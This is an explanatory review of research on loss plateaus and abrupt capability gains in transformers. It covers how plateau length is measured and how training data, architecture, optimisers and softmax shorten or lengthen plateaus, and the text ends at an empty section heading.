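# Length of loss plateaus before abrupt capability gains in transformers

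## What is a loss plateau, and how is its length measured?

A loss plateau is a stretch of a neural network's training during which its error barely falls, followed by a sharp drop. Plateaus are common when transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, learn arithmetic, pattern matching and other tasks governed by one exact rule. Some last a hundred-odd training steps and others tens of thousands, and in some experiments training ends before any drop occurs. The length matters in practice because a long plateau uses a lot of computation for little improvement. It also matters to the dispute over whether AI systems acquire abilities suddenly, since the drop at the end of a plateau looks like a sudden gain in ability.

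The training loss measures how far a network's predictions are from the correct answers, so lower is better. At each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, and an algorithm called the optimiser uses the resulting loss to slightly adjust all the network's weights in a direction that should reduce the loss.

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which may represent pieces of words, digits or other symbols. Its attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every token available to it and takes a weighted average of their information. The table of these weights is the head's attention pattern. Small networks called MLPs sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random starting parameters and other random choices, so comparing runs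 that differ only in their seed shows how much the results depend on chance.

Researchers use the term "abrupt learning" when training loss falls suddenly after a plateau without any change to the training procedure at that moment. The definition excludes such changes because adjusting a setting mid-run, such as the size of the updates, can also make the loss fall.

### A worked example: filling in a matrix

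Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, studied a plateau in a task small enough to analyze in detail. They used BERT, a transformer that normally learns language by restoring hidden words in a sentence, and had it restore hidden numbers in a table. Each table was a 7×7 matrix, and each entry had a 30% chance of being hidden. The matrices had rank 2, so two numbers per row and two per column determine the whole table. The visible entries are therefore usually enough to work out the hidden ones, if the network combines the right rows and columns.

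The network had 4 layers with 8 attention heads each. It trained for 50,000 steps on 256 new matrices per step, with constant optimiser settings. The loss was the mean squared error over all 49 entries. Because the data were always new, the network could not lower its loss by memorising examples. Gopalani and Hu (2025), who also trained on new data in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, note that training loss and test loss then practically coincide.

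The loss plateaued until roughly step 15,000 and then fell suddenly. It ended near 0.004, below the error of nuclear norm minimisation, a classical matrix completion method.

During the plateau, the network copied the visible entries and output zero for the hidden ones. To check this, Gopalani and colleagues replaced the symbol for "hidden" with the token for an arbitrary number, such as 0.44. The network returned 0.44 at those positions, with a squared error of about 0.0004 at step 4,000, whereas a network computing the missing entries should have ignored the substitute. It did the same on random matrices, which lack the low-rank structure needed to infer missing entries.

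The height of the plateau follows from this behaviour. The experimenters built each matrix from random numbers drawn evenly between −1 and 1, and the entry in row i and column j is

X(i,j) = U(i,1)·V(j,1) + U(i,2)·V(j,2).

A model that predicts zero for every hidden entry has a mean squared error equal to the variance of the entries, because their mean is zero. Each entry is the sum of two products of independent numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Each number has variance 1/3, so each product has variance (1/3)² = 1/9 and each entry has variance 2 × 1/9 ≈ 0.222. The measured error on hidden entries at step 4,000 was 0.2236, close to this value. Hidden entries make up 30% of the table and the visible ones contribute almost nothing to the loss, so the total loss should level off near 0.3 × 0.222 ≈ 0.067, about seventeen times its final value.

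Zero is also the best available answer for a network that makes no use of the other entries. A rule like this, which gets the easy part of a task right and guesses crudely on the rest, is a partial solution. Other tasks have different partial solutions. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) used an image-labelling task in which the network's input contained two candidate labels. The loss plateaued at log 2 ≈ 0.69, the value for an even guess between two options, whereas an even guess among all five labels in the task would have given a loss of log 5 ≈ 1.61. So the network had already learned that the answer was one of the two labels in its input, but not which one.

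In the matrix task, the network did not use attention before the drop in loss. Gopalani and colleagues showed this by intervening on the network before and after the drop. In one test they forced every attention head to spread its weight equally over all tokens, which destroys any information in the attention patterns. In another they put the attention weights from the fully trained network into the step-4,000 network. In a third they shuffled the positional embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the table.

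| Network | Intervention | Error on visible entries | Error on hidden entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4,000 | None | 0.00034 | 0.2236 |
| Step 4,000 | Uniform attention | 0.00032 | 0.2236 |
| Step 4,000 | Attention weights from step 50,000 | 0.005 | 0.2246 |
| Step 50,000 | None | 0.00009 | 0.0128 |
| Step 50,000 | Uniform attention | 0.0037 | 0.2183 |
| Step 50,000 | Shuffled positions | 0.00024 | 0.5687 |

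During the plateau, erasing the attention patterns had almost no effect. After the drop, erasing them returned the error on hidden entries almost exactly to its plateau level but made copying only slightly worse. Shuffling the positions raised the error further, to more than twice that of answering zero, presumably because the network kept computing but used the wrong cells. The attention patterns had also become interpretable. Some heads attended to tokens in the same row as the entry in question, and others to tokens in the same column. A group of nine heads attended only to visible entries, and making their attention uniform multiplied the total loss by about 13.

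In the transplant in the third line of the table, finished attention weights did not rescue the plateau network, so good attention weights alone are not enough; they have to fit the embeddings and MLPs around them. The experimenters also took the finished network, reset one type of component to random values, froze everything else and trained only that component. The MLPs and the token embeddings (the vectors that stand for the numbers) recovered with no visible plateau. The attention layers still went through a plateau and a sudden drop, though the drop came earlier than in ordinary training. Positional embeddings had the longest plateau, with the drop just before step 40,000, far later than when the whole network trained together. A plausible reason is that the frozen parts were already fitted to one particular arrangement of positions, whereas in an ordinary run both sides can adjust to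 each other.

The model also changed a good deal while the loss was flat. Between steps 1,000 and 14,000, the error on visible entries fell by a factor of about 27, from 0.00093 to 0.000034, but this barely affected the total loss of 0.067. The token embeddings were already close to their final arrangement, ordered by sign and size, before the loss dropped. The positional embeddings became organized by column only afterwards.

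Gopalani and colleagues then varied the set-up. Going from 4 layers to 6 made the drop happen earlier, but 8 or 12 layers made little further difference. With 64 numbers per token, the network never completed matrices accurately, and with 128 it still did worse than wider networks. To vary the task's difficulty, they trained a 12-layer, 12-head network on 10×10 matrices of rank 1, 2 and 3. The step at which the drop occurred shifted progressively with rank, and the final loss grew about tenfold with each added rank, from roughly 0.00002 to 0.002. Extending that trend gives a loss of 0.02 for rank 4, and the network did not solve rank 4 to low error.

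Which part of a task is easy depends partly on the network's architecture. In one variant, a small GPT-style network read the incomplete matrix and then wrote out the full one token by token. Its loss also plateaued and then dropped, but the drop came when it learned to copy the visible numbers. In BERT, each visible number is already at the position where the model must output it, so copying needs no attention. The GPT-style network has to fetch the number from earlier in the sequence, and its attention heads changed abruptly when it began to do so. It never matched BERT on the missing entries.

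### Dating the end of a plateau

Comparing plateau lengths across many runs requires a rule for calculating the length from each loss curve. Researchers use several such rules, and each can mismeasure the plateau.

The simplest way to mark the end of a plateau is with a fixed loss threshold. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the first step at which the loss falls below 1.3 in one of its tasks. This works when all the runs being compared plateau at the same loss. It would fail for matrices of different rank, whose plateaus have different heights. By the derivation above, the error on hidden entries during the plateau is r/9 for rank r, or about 0.11 for rank 1, 0.22 for rank 2 and 0.33 for rank 3. With a threshold of 0.2, a rank-1 run would be counted as finished while it was still on its plateau.

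Relative thresholds adapt to the task because they are set as a fraction of the initial loss. For a regression task, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, measured the time until the loss reached 0.2 of its initial value. But a partial solution may already account for much of the fall. In the matrix task, an untrained network that outputs values near zero would start at a total loss of about 0.22, and copying alone brings that down to 0.067. The loss would reach half its initial value within the first thousand steps, so the time measured with that threshold would not include the plateau. A threshold of 0.2 of the initial loss would be 0.044, which is below the plateau.

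A safer approach is to set the exit threshold relative to the plateau's own loss. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026), a study of an alternative to the standard way of computing weight updates, sets the exit at the first step where the loss falls below 0.9 times that of a constant prediction. To identify the plateau's start, it also requires the smoothed loss to first stay within 3% of that constant-prediction loss for at least 50 steps. Most other rules count from step zero. *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) similarly divides each task's loss by the loss of the best guess that ignores the examples in the input, so that every plateau has a height of 1.

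Some studies use accuracy to mark the end of the plateau. In a recall task, Zucchet and colleagues set the threshold at 5% of answers correct, a figure they call arbitrary. They used accuracy because the loss from random guessing varies with vocabulary size. *Breaking through the learning plateaus of in-context learning in Transformer* (2023) uses 17% because accuracy stayed below that level until the transition. The threshold must be higher than the accuracy of any partial solution the network has already learned. In the image-labelling task of Singh and colleagues, the network was right half the time on the plateau, so it would have passed both thresholds before the plateau ended.

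The last approach fits a shape to the whole curve. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) fits three straight segments (flat, rising, levelling off) and dates the change to the first bend. The curve is a score for induction heads, not the loss. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The first bend marks the start of the change, whereas a threshold marks some point partway through. The date also depends on which curve is used. In a sample run, accuracy rose slightly later than the paper's other measures, because a prediction counts as correct only once the network ranks the right token first.

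These rules all give nearly the same answer when the drop is steep but can differ a lot when it is not, so Kim and colleagues reported the time to leave the plateau separately from the time to finish learning. The two were close for linear regression trained alone, at 35,600 and 41,100 steps. For one parity task (deciding whether the product of two hidden inputs is positive or negative), trained alongside a second task, they averaged 26,500 and 43,900 steps. Zucchet and colleagues had to change their rule in one set of experiments because the speed of learning after the drop varied widely between runs. They used a loss of 0.4 instead, close to the starting value of 0.5, and warn that this partly explains why those plateau lengths do not match the others.

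If a run never leaves the plateau, it gives only a lower bound on the plateau's length, whichever rule is used. Kim and colleagues trained on some parity tasks for a million steps without an escape, and Baherwani and colleagues saw no progress on the longest inputs within their 10,000-step limit. Averaging only the runs that escaped underestimates the length. Baherwani and colleagues also found that language models identical except for their seed acquired the same ability at quite different points in training, and that some of the smaller ones never acquired it. A single reported figure, such as step 15,000, is therefore best read as one sample from a range.

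### Steps, examples and tokens

The unit of length can change a comparison as much as the rule does. Suppose one run leaves its plateau after 10,000 steps with 32 examples per batch, and another after 2,000 steps with 256 per batch. The second run took one-fifth as many steps but saw 60% more examples (2,000 × 256 = 512,000, compared with 10,000 × 32 = 320,000).

Both counts are valid. The number of steps measures how many times the optimiser adjusted the weights, and it tracks waiting time if the hardware can process a larger batch in parallel. The number of examples measures how much data the network needed and, for a given network and input length, roughly how much computation. For language models the natural unit is the token, and the number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by the batch size and the length of each text. The matrix network's plateau lasted about 3.8 million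 matrices, or 188 million tokens.

The reversal also happens in real experiments. Aoyama and colleagues found that with smaller batches, induction heads formed later when measured in steps but earlier when measured in tokens. A claim that a setting "shortens the plateau" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the unit whenever batch size or input length differs between runs.

### Grokking, and two meanings of emergence

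Abrupt learning is easily confused with grokking. In abrupt learning, the training loss stays high and then falls, as Baherwani and colleagues also stress. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) defines grokking as the delayed emergence of generalisation after a model has reached high training accuracy. The network first fits its training examples, often by memorising them, but performs badly on new ones until much later.

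Grokking and abrupt learning are measured differently. For grokking, the length is the time between fitting the training data and reaching a target accuracy on new data, which Gning and Dohmatob set at 95% in their experiments. For abrupt learning, a single curve is enough. The matrix experiment could not have produced grokking in this sense, because it had no fixed training set to memorise. When the training set is fixed and limited, both can occur in the same run, and they can't be distinguished from a flat test curve alone.

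"Emergence" is also used in two ways. Emergence over training is the sudden appearance of an ability as one model trains for longer, as happens at the end of a plateau. Emergence over scale is a jump between finished models of different sizes, where the small ones fail at a task and the large ones succeed. Emergence over training can produce emergence over scale. If larger models leave a plateau sooner and every model trains for the same number of steps, a comparison of finished models will show a jump at the smallest size whose plateau ends before training does.

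Zucchet and colleagues point out that results on emergence in large models mostly plot performance against total computation, which is roughly model size multiplied by the number of training steps. A jump on such a plot could come from longer training, a larger model or a combination of the two.

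## Which properties of the training data lengthen or shorten the plateau?

In small experiments, changing only the training data can move the end of a plateau by a factor of fifty or more. Longer inputs and more items to tell apart usually delay it. Repetition and mixing in related tasks bring it forward. The reasons are easiest to see in a network simple enough to analyze.

### Learning three parts at once

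Singh and colleagues trained transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs on the image-labelling task described above. Each input shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The network has to output that character's label. The labels assigned to characters change at random from one input to the next, so memorizing the pairings doesn't help. The plateau ended when induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

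For an induction head to work here, a first-layer head at each label's position must fetch the character just before it. A second-layer head must then match the final character against the fetched ones to find the right label, and copy that label to the output.

To find out how these parts affect each other's learning, the experimenters used "clamping", which fixes part of the network's computation at its correct value throughout training while the rest learns as usual. When they clamped fetching, the loss still fell suddenly, but the drop took little more than a third as long. When they clamped both fetching and matching, so that only copying was left to learn, the plateau disappeared and the loss fell along a smooth exponential curve. The network also learned matching almost smoothly when the other two parts were clamped. Copying mattered more than expected, since earlier work had mostly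 treated it as easy and concentrated on matching.

Clamping also shows whether a change in the data slows the learning of matching or copying. Increasing the number of different characters (the classes) or the number of labels delayed the drop. More classes slowed only matching, while more labels slowed only copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that a more precise match or copy takes longer to learn. The pattern held for most seeds, though networks with 15 labels sometimes learned as quickly as those with 10.

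They explain the plateau itself with a small mathematical model in which three vectors have to multiply together to give a target. A simplified version with single numbers a, b and c shows the same effect. Let the loss be

½(1 − abc)².

Each part learns slowly while the other two are small, because the gradient on a has size (1 − abc)·bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the gradient is 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If a starts at 0.1 but b and c are clamped at 1, it is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, about ninety times larger.

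At a = b = c = 0 every gradient is zero, but raising all three numbers together lowers the loss. This is a saddle point, and a network that starts near one moves away from it slowly. Suppose all the factors start at the same small value x and grow together. With three factors, each grows at a rate of about x², and reaching a size near 1 takes time of order 1/x. With two, the rate is about x and the time is of order ln(1/x). A single factor has no plateau. For x = 0.01, three factors take roughly 100 units of time and two take about 4.6.

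The starting point therefore matters a great deal when several parts have to grow together. This may be why Singh and colleagues got different plateau lengths from different heads of the same network. They trained it eight times from the same starting weights, each time with only one of its eight second-layer heads switched on. Every head learned the task, but at different times and always later than the full network. Adding one more head to the fastest one brought the loss curve close to the full network's.

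### Longer inputs

Input length affects how weak the useful signal is at the start of training. Zucchet and colleagues studied this with a regression task whose input is a sequence of T vectors, each made of d random numbers. The answer is a fixed linear transformation of just one of the vectors, so the network has to learn both the transformation and which vector to attend to. Attention that concentrates on a few tokens is called sparse attention.

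Their toy model has one attention score per position and one weight matrix. Attention starts out uniform, so the relevant vector gets a share of only 1/T. Let w measure how far the weight matrix has moved towards the correct transformation, and let Δa be the relevant vector's lead in attention score. Both start at zero, and early in training they follow

dw/dt ≈ (1 + Δa)/(√d·T)  and  dΔa/dt ≈ w/(√d·T).

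At first only the weights w grow, because attention receives no signal until w is partly right. Once w is above zero, attention shifts towards the relevant vector, which strengthens the signal for w and speeds up the shift in attention. This feedback produces the sudden drop in loss. Both rates are inversely proportional to √d·T, so the time to escape the plateau is proportional to √d·T, apart from a slowly growing logarithm.

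Zucchet and colleagues then measured plateau lengths and fitted power laws to them for the toy model, a real transformer with two layers and four heads, and a recall task. In the recall task, the input is a list of key–value pairs followed by one of the keys, and the network has to output the matching value. The table gives each fitted exponent and, in brackets, how doubling the quantity changes the plateau's length. B is the number of times the relevant item appears in the input.

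| Set-up | Input length | Dimension or vocabulary | Repeats in the input (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, regression | 0.99 (×1.99) | 0.49 (×1.40) | −0.99 (×0.50) |
| Transformer, regression | 0.80 (×1.74) | 1.29 (×2.45) | −0.80 (×0.57) |
| Transformer, recall | 2.25 (×4.76) | 0.79 (×1.73) | not fitted |

For the recall task, input length means the number of pairs. The toy model's plateau lengths are measured in the continuous time of an idealised gradient descent and the transformers' in training steps, so only the exponents can be compared.

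The toy model matches the theory almost exactly. The transformer's plateau also lengthens with T and d, but the exponents are quite different, so the formula poorly predicts how much longer a real plateau will get. Part of the difference comes from the task, because in the transformer version the relevant vector's position changed from input to input and an extra number marked which vector it was. When the experimenters kept the position fixed in a separate comparison, the exponent for T fell from 0.58 to about 0.3. Network size mattered much less. Doubling the number of heads lengthened the plateau by about 12%, and doubling the number of layers lengthened it by about 4%.

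The optimiser had a far larger effect. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, while Adam, the optimiser in most of these experiments, rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. With a one-layer, one-head transformer, SGD took up to almost a hundred times as many steps as Adam to leave the plateau on the hardest versions of the task. Doubling the input length multiplied the plateau by 2.1 under SGD and by 1.5 under Adam. This is roughly what we would expect if tiny gradients cause the plateau, since Adam enlarges steps that would otherwise be tiny.

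Zucchet and colleagues think the exponent in the recall task is as high as 2.25 because the network has to learn two sparse attention patterns together, one in each layer, and each adds to the exponent. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) provide some theoretical support for this in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They reduced a two-layer transformer to three adjustable numbers, which control the same fetching, matching and copying that Singh and colleagues isolated, and proved that the time until the induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length. However, the proof assumes idealised gradient descent from zero weights, and Adam changed the exponents in the regression task considerably, so the closeness of 2 and 2.25 may be partly coincidence.

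Longer inputs can shorten the plateau. In the cellular-automaton tasks of Baherwani and colleagues, some plateaus initially got shorter as the input grew, because the extra tokens carried useful information.

### Repetition

Repeating the relevant item B times in the input, which Zucchet and colleagues call in-context repetition, gives it B times the weight while attention is still uniform and reduces the toy model's escape time to about √d·T/B. In the recall task, this repetition made the ability appear up to four times sooner, even on test inputs without repetition.

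Repetition across training examples also shortens the plateau, but through a different mechanism. In the regression task, one particular vector appeared in the relevant position with probability p, and a random vector appeared there otherwise. The network quickly learns the transformation for the repeated vector, which is enough to start shifting attention to the right position and so speeds up learning for the other vectors. In theory, this divides the plateau length by √(p²d + (1−p)²). With d = 64 and the repeated vector in a quarter of the examples, the plateau should be a little less than half as long. The real transformer followed the same trend but not a clean power law. In the recall task, showing two of the tokens more often as the query gave a speed-up of about two times.

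Too much repetition led networks to overfit by learning strategies that fail on ordinary inputs. For example, when the queried key appears several times in the input, a network can do well by choosing the most frequent value without looking up the key. The training loss alone would not reveal this problem, because it always fell sooner with more repetition. In some heavily repeated runs, accuracy on ordinary inputs began to rise only late in training.

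These experiments use artificial sequences. Aoyama and colleagues also varied repetition in natural text by choosing how many training passages contain a repeated pair of tokens.

### The number of facts

Repetition also matters when the network has to store information in its weights. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter language model on short biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The biographies varied in wording, and the test used new sentences about people from the training data.

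The model soon learned which birthplaces and employers were common. Its loss then plateaued at the lowest value achievable from these overall frequencies alone, without information about any individual. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears, so the model had trained on roughly the same number of biographies per person when it left the plateau, regardless of how many people were in the data. Zucchet and colleagues interpret this as support for a statistical explanation, in which the model needs several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the attributes belong to that person.

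Attention also contributes to the plateau here. The experimenters trained a new model from scratch, using attention patterns from a copy they had trained earlier. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from step 500 or 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because at that stage the copy attended to words such as "works for", which reveal the type of attribute, and neglected the person's name. In the matrix experiment, fully trained attention weights did not move a network off its plateau, but the experimenters tested that network without training it further after the transplant. Here, the rest of the model could adapt to the new patterns during training.

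Showing the model some people more often than others shortened the plateau, as expected if its length depends on how often the model sees each person. In the experiment, the i-th person appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, so everyone appears equally often when α = 0. Plateaus were shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. At α = 0.7, the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth. With larger α the plateau grew again, probably because the model overfitted to the few people it saw most.

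After the plateau, uneven data become a disadvantage because the model learns about the rarest people last. Training on a subset of the people first and switching to the whole population later therefore worked best. By the end, the model had learned more than it did with either equal or uneven frequencies throughout, and the gains were clearest when the population was large. Most of these comparisons used one seed per setting, although the runs repeated with five seeds varied little.

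### Mixing tasks

Kim and colleagues found that more variety can shorten the plateau, which looks like the opposite of the results so far. They compared transformers trained on one in-context learning task, in which the network has to work out a rule from examples in its input, with transformers trained on several at once. In a language task, the network saw four words and had to infer from examples which position held the answer. When trained on this task alone, the network was still on its plateau after 180,000 steps. When half the training examples came from a two-word version of the same task, the plateau lasted 3,200 steps.

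Numerical tasks showed a similar pattern. The network left the plateau on linear regression after 35,600 steps when it trained on that task alone, and after 1,900 steps when it trained on five other tasks as well. Both runs used batches of 64 sequences, and the joint run split each batch equally among the six tasks. The network had therefore seen about 20,000 linear regression sequences when it left the plateau in the joint run, compared with 2.3 million in the single-task run.

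Training on several tasks together may shorten the plateau because an easy task gets the network started and the harder ones benefit. That could explain the word-picking result, but it can't fully explain the numerical tasks, because even the easiest of those six left its plateau sooner when trained with the others. It took 9,700 steps alone, whereas all six took at most 3,200 together.

Kim and colleagues propose that the tasks share some common structure, that the plateau is long because this structure is slow to learn, and that seeing it in several tasks makes it easier to learn. To test this, they took networks that had just left the plateau on one task and trained them on another. The second plateau was much shorter than usual. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) provides further evidence from regression tasks that partly overlap. The network first learned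 the part common to all the tasks, and the overall loss did not start to fall until it had.

This largely removes the conflict with the earlier results, because the two kinds of variety have different effects. Adding people, labels or characters gives the network more items to distinguish within one task, and each item appears less often or needs a more precise match. Adding a related task gives the network another way to learn the part that all the tasks need. This distinction also fits a result by Park and colleagues (2024), cited in the fact-learning study by Zucchet and colleagues. Transformers trained on sequences from a set of random processes of the same type had shorter plateaus when the set was less varied, but they also generalised less well. None of these experiments changed both kinds of variety in the same network, so the explanation remains a reasonable reading of separate results.

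Nobody has identified the structure that the tasks share, so it is also hard to predict which tasks will shorten each other's plateaus. Kim and colleagues first trained networks on a retrieval task solved by an induction head, the obvious candidate for this structure, and the plateaus on the other tasks did not get much shorter. Mixing two tasks can also shorten the plateau for only one of them. Mixing quadratic regression with Regbench, a task that uses sequences generated by random automata, shortened the plateau for quadratic regression and left Regbench's unchanged.

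## How do architecture and training settings change the plateau?

On the same data, a plateau can last from a hundred steps to more than ten thousand, depending on the network and how it is trained. In many of the experiments, the changes that shorten the plateau most make it easier for the network to learn the right attention pattern.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Gopalani and Hu studied a task in which the network reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16 and writes out 16 more. The first output copies the first input. Every later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, modulo 17, so an input beginning 5, 14, 9 has an output beginning 5, 2, 6. A transformer with one layer and one attention head can solve the task perfectly.

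The network soon learned a partial solution, which was to copy the first number. In the remaining positions it mostly repeated itself, and within about 50 steps, around 80% of neighbouring outputs were identical. The hidden states, the internal vectors from which the network computes its outputs, also became nearly parallel at every position except the first. Their average cosine similarity reached about 0.95, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

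Gopalani and Hu tracked the share of attention on the correct input positions, which rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. Much of the increase came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely fell.

Transformers seem to learn repetition very easily. When the correct answer was the first number repeated 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Language models go through a similar phase early in pretraining, when their hidden states are nearly parallel. In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, the average similarity between hidden states fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. The experimenters did not intervene on language models, so these measurements don't show that near-parallel states delay any particular ability in them.

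In the small network, multiplying the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training changed how quickly the network converged. With a constant of 10 from the first step, it converged sooner, and similarity peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. With constants of 0.2 and 0.5, it took much longer to converge, and its outputs stayed repetitive throughout the longer plateau.

Researchers gave new networks some pretrained parts and trained the rest from scratch. When attention and embeddings were pretrained, the rest learned quickly, without a significant plateau. The plateau remained when MLPs or embeddings were pretrained but attention was not.

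Gopalani and Hu left open why attention is slow to learn. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) partly answer this in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* for a simpler task, deciding whether a sequence contains one particular symbol. The network has one attention head and an output layer with a weight for each symbol, and it must learn which symbol matters.

One proof shows that the order of learning matters when attention starts out uniform. If the network makes one attention update and then trains only its output layer, it fails for at least one choice of symbol. It succeeds if it updates the output layer once, then attention once, and then trains the output layer further. An output layer that does not yet favour the right symbol provides little useful signal for learning where to attend. The toy model of Zucchet and colleagues behaves similarly. However, the proof doesn't predict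 how long a plateau lasts, and ordinary training updates all the layers together.

### Finding a few positions among many

Baherwani and colleagues measured how the difficulty of finding an attention pattern affects training, using two artificial tasks in which they knew the correct pattern.

In the linear-map task, the network reads S random bits and outputs S more. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of s particular input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Different outputs use different input bits, but the choice stays fixed throughout a run. With S = 16 and s = 3, a one-layer network with eight heads learned the output bits abruptly at different times, so the overall loss had several plateaus. During one drop in the loss, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus on the bits needed for one output. The order in which the network learned the outputs varied with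 the seed.

With 8 input bits, the network could learn the task no matter how many of the bits each output depended on. With 16, the task was hardest when each output depended on about half the bits. With 32, the network almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on just one bit or on all of them. The number of possible patterns gives a rough idea of why. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose 8, but only one way to choose all 16.

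The cellular-automaton task has a simpler pattern. A state is a row of S cells, each in one of four colours. A lookup table determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. In the main experiment, each sequence contained 16 successive states and followed one of 256 tables. The network therefore had to find the three relevant cells and work out which table applied.

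Each increase in state size multiplied the length of the plateau, although the three-cell pattern did not change. At S = 512, where a full sequence is 8,192 tokens long, no model made progress within 10,000 steps. Raising the attention scores of the correct cells cut the plateau to about 100 steps at every state size. The experimenters counted the plateau as over when the loss reached 1.3, slightly below the loss from guessing evenly among four colours (log 4 ≈ 1.39).

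Changing the number of lookup tables or colours mostly left the plateau's length unchanged, except where the task became too hard to learn. These changes can still affect how much training the network needs after the plateau.

The experimenters kept the number of tokens per batch fixed, so a larger state size also meant fewer sequences per step. That could have contributed to the longer plateaus, but it can't account for most of the delay, because the networks that got help with attention learned quickly from the same batches. The help gave those networks part of the answer, so it identifies the bottleneck but isn't practical when nobody knows the right attention pattern.

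### Heads, layers and alternatives to attention

Changes in architecture affect the linear-map and cellular-automaton tasks differently. Baherwani and colleagues started from a network of width 128 with eight heads, using one layer for linear maps and four for cellular automata. Head dimension is the number of values each head works with.

| Change | Linear map | Cellular automata |
|---|---|---|
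| More heads of the same dimension | Lower final loss | Lower final loss |
| 128 heads of dimension 1 | Learns quickly | Learns much more slowly than with fewer, larger heads |
| More layers | No gain, and 8 or 12 layers fail within 10,000 steps | Faster learning and lower final loss with many lookup tables |
| MLP-Mixer instead of a transformer | About ten times faster | Worse |
| Recurrent models instead of a transformer | Worse | Worse |

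Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern separately, so more heads give a network more chances to find the right one. Consistent with this, Singh and colleagues found that extra heads speed up learning. But in Zucchet and colleagues' regression task, doubling the number of heads made the plateau slightly longer. Extra heads may have helped with the linear map because it needs a different pattern for each output bit, whereas the regression task needed attention to just one vector. The head comparisons in the table use final loss, which depends on what happens after the plateau as well as on the plateau's length.

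Very small heads may be enough for linear maps because the computation is simple once the network has found the right bits. In the cellular-automaton task, the heads probably also need room to represent which lookup table applies.

The same difference may explain the effect of depth. A single layer can solve the linear map, and more attention layers may only make one precise pattern harder to learn. The cellular-automaton task with many tables needs several layers because the network has to infer the table and then apply it. Extra layers did not help when there was only one table. In matrix completion, extra depth helped only up to a point.

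Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, argue that escape time depends more on the number of layers that start with small weights than on total depth. Their theory covers fully connected networks without attention. With two or three small layers, the escape time grows as it did with two or three factors in the previous section. Each further layer that starts at a small scale ε multiplies the time by about 1/ε, up to constant factors, which is 100 for ε = 0.01. Extra layers that start at normal size change only those constants.

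Starting values can matter a great deal in transformers too. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) studies a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, with a small component called a router controlling when it stops. With the standard starting value for the router's bias, only 4 of 13 runs got more than 20% of test answers exactly right, and these improved abruptly. A lower starting value made the network begin with more repetitions. With this change, all the configurations that had failed with one seed succeeded, and their accuracy rose smoothly.

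MLP-Mixer replaces attention with a small network that learns directly how to combine positions. This suits the linear map, where the relevant positions never change. MLP-Mixer was the only architecture in the comparison to make progress with 32 input bits. In the cellular-automaton task, it probably has to learn the three-cell pattern separately for every position, whereas attention can reuse it.

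The recurrent models included Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, which compress what they have read into a fixed-size memory. Some of them may have needed more training, since *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) reports long plateaus followed by abrupt improvement in recurrent models on recall tasks.

### Softmax

An earlier explanation for long plateaus concerns softmax, the function that turns a head's raw scores into attention weights that add up to 1. In *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) trained vision transformers on pictures of two digits and two items of clothing. The network had to name one item if the digits matched and the other if they didn't. A network that recognises clothing but ignores the digits gets 40–55% right, and the transformers stayed near this level before improving suddenly.

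The network's internal representations contained the digits during the plateau, but the network did not compare them. Its attention to the regions with the digits was weak and nearly uniform. When softmax weights are small and similar, changing the scores has little effect on the output, so the gradients are small. In the first layer, the weights that determine attention scores had gradients about 3 to 10 times smaller than the weights that determine what information attention passes on.

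Hoffmann and colleagues tested this explanation by making attention more concentrated with NormSoftmax, which rescales the raw attention scores according to how much they vary. The standard transformer left the plateau in 7 of 10 runs, after an average of 207 epochs (passes through the training data). With NormSoftmax, all 10 runs left it, after an average of 28 epochs. The true difference is probably larger, because the standard transformer's average excludes the three runs that never left the plateau.

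Enlarging the small gradients directly also helped on this task, reducing the average to 119 epochs. The same method failed in all four runs of a harder version in which the digits and clothing swapped places. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the failures to the digits producing much weaker gradients than the clothing, an imbalance that remains when every gradient is enlarged.

Gopalani and colleagues object that a shorter plateau does not explain why the loss then drops sharply. Gopalani and Hu later removed softmax from their network and still found a plateau followed by a sudden drop. Putting softmax back made the plateau longer, so softmax seems to lengthen plateaus but is not necessary for them.

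### Dataset size, learning rate and batch size

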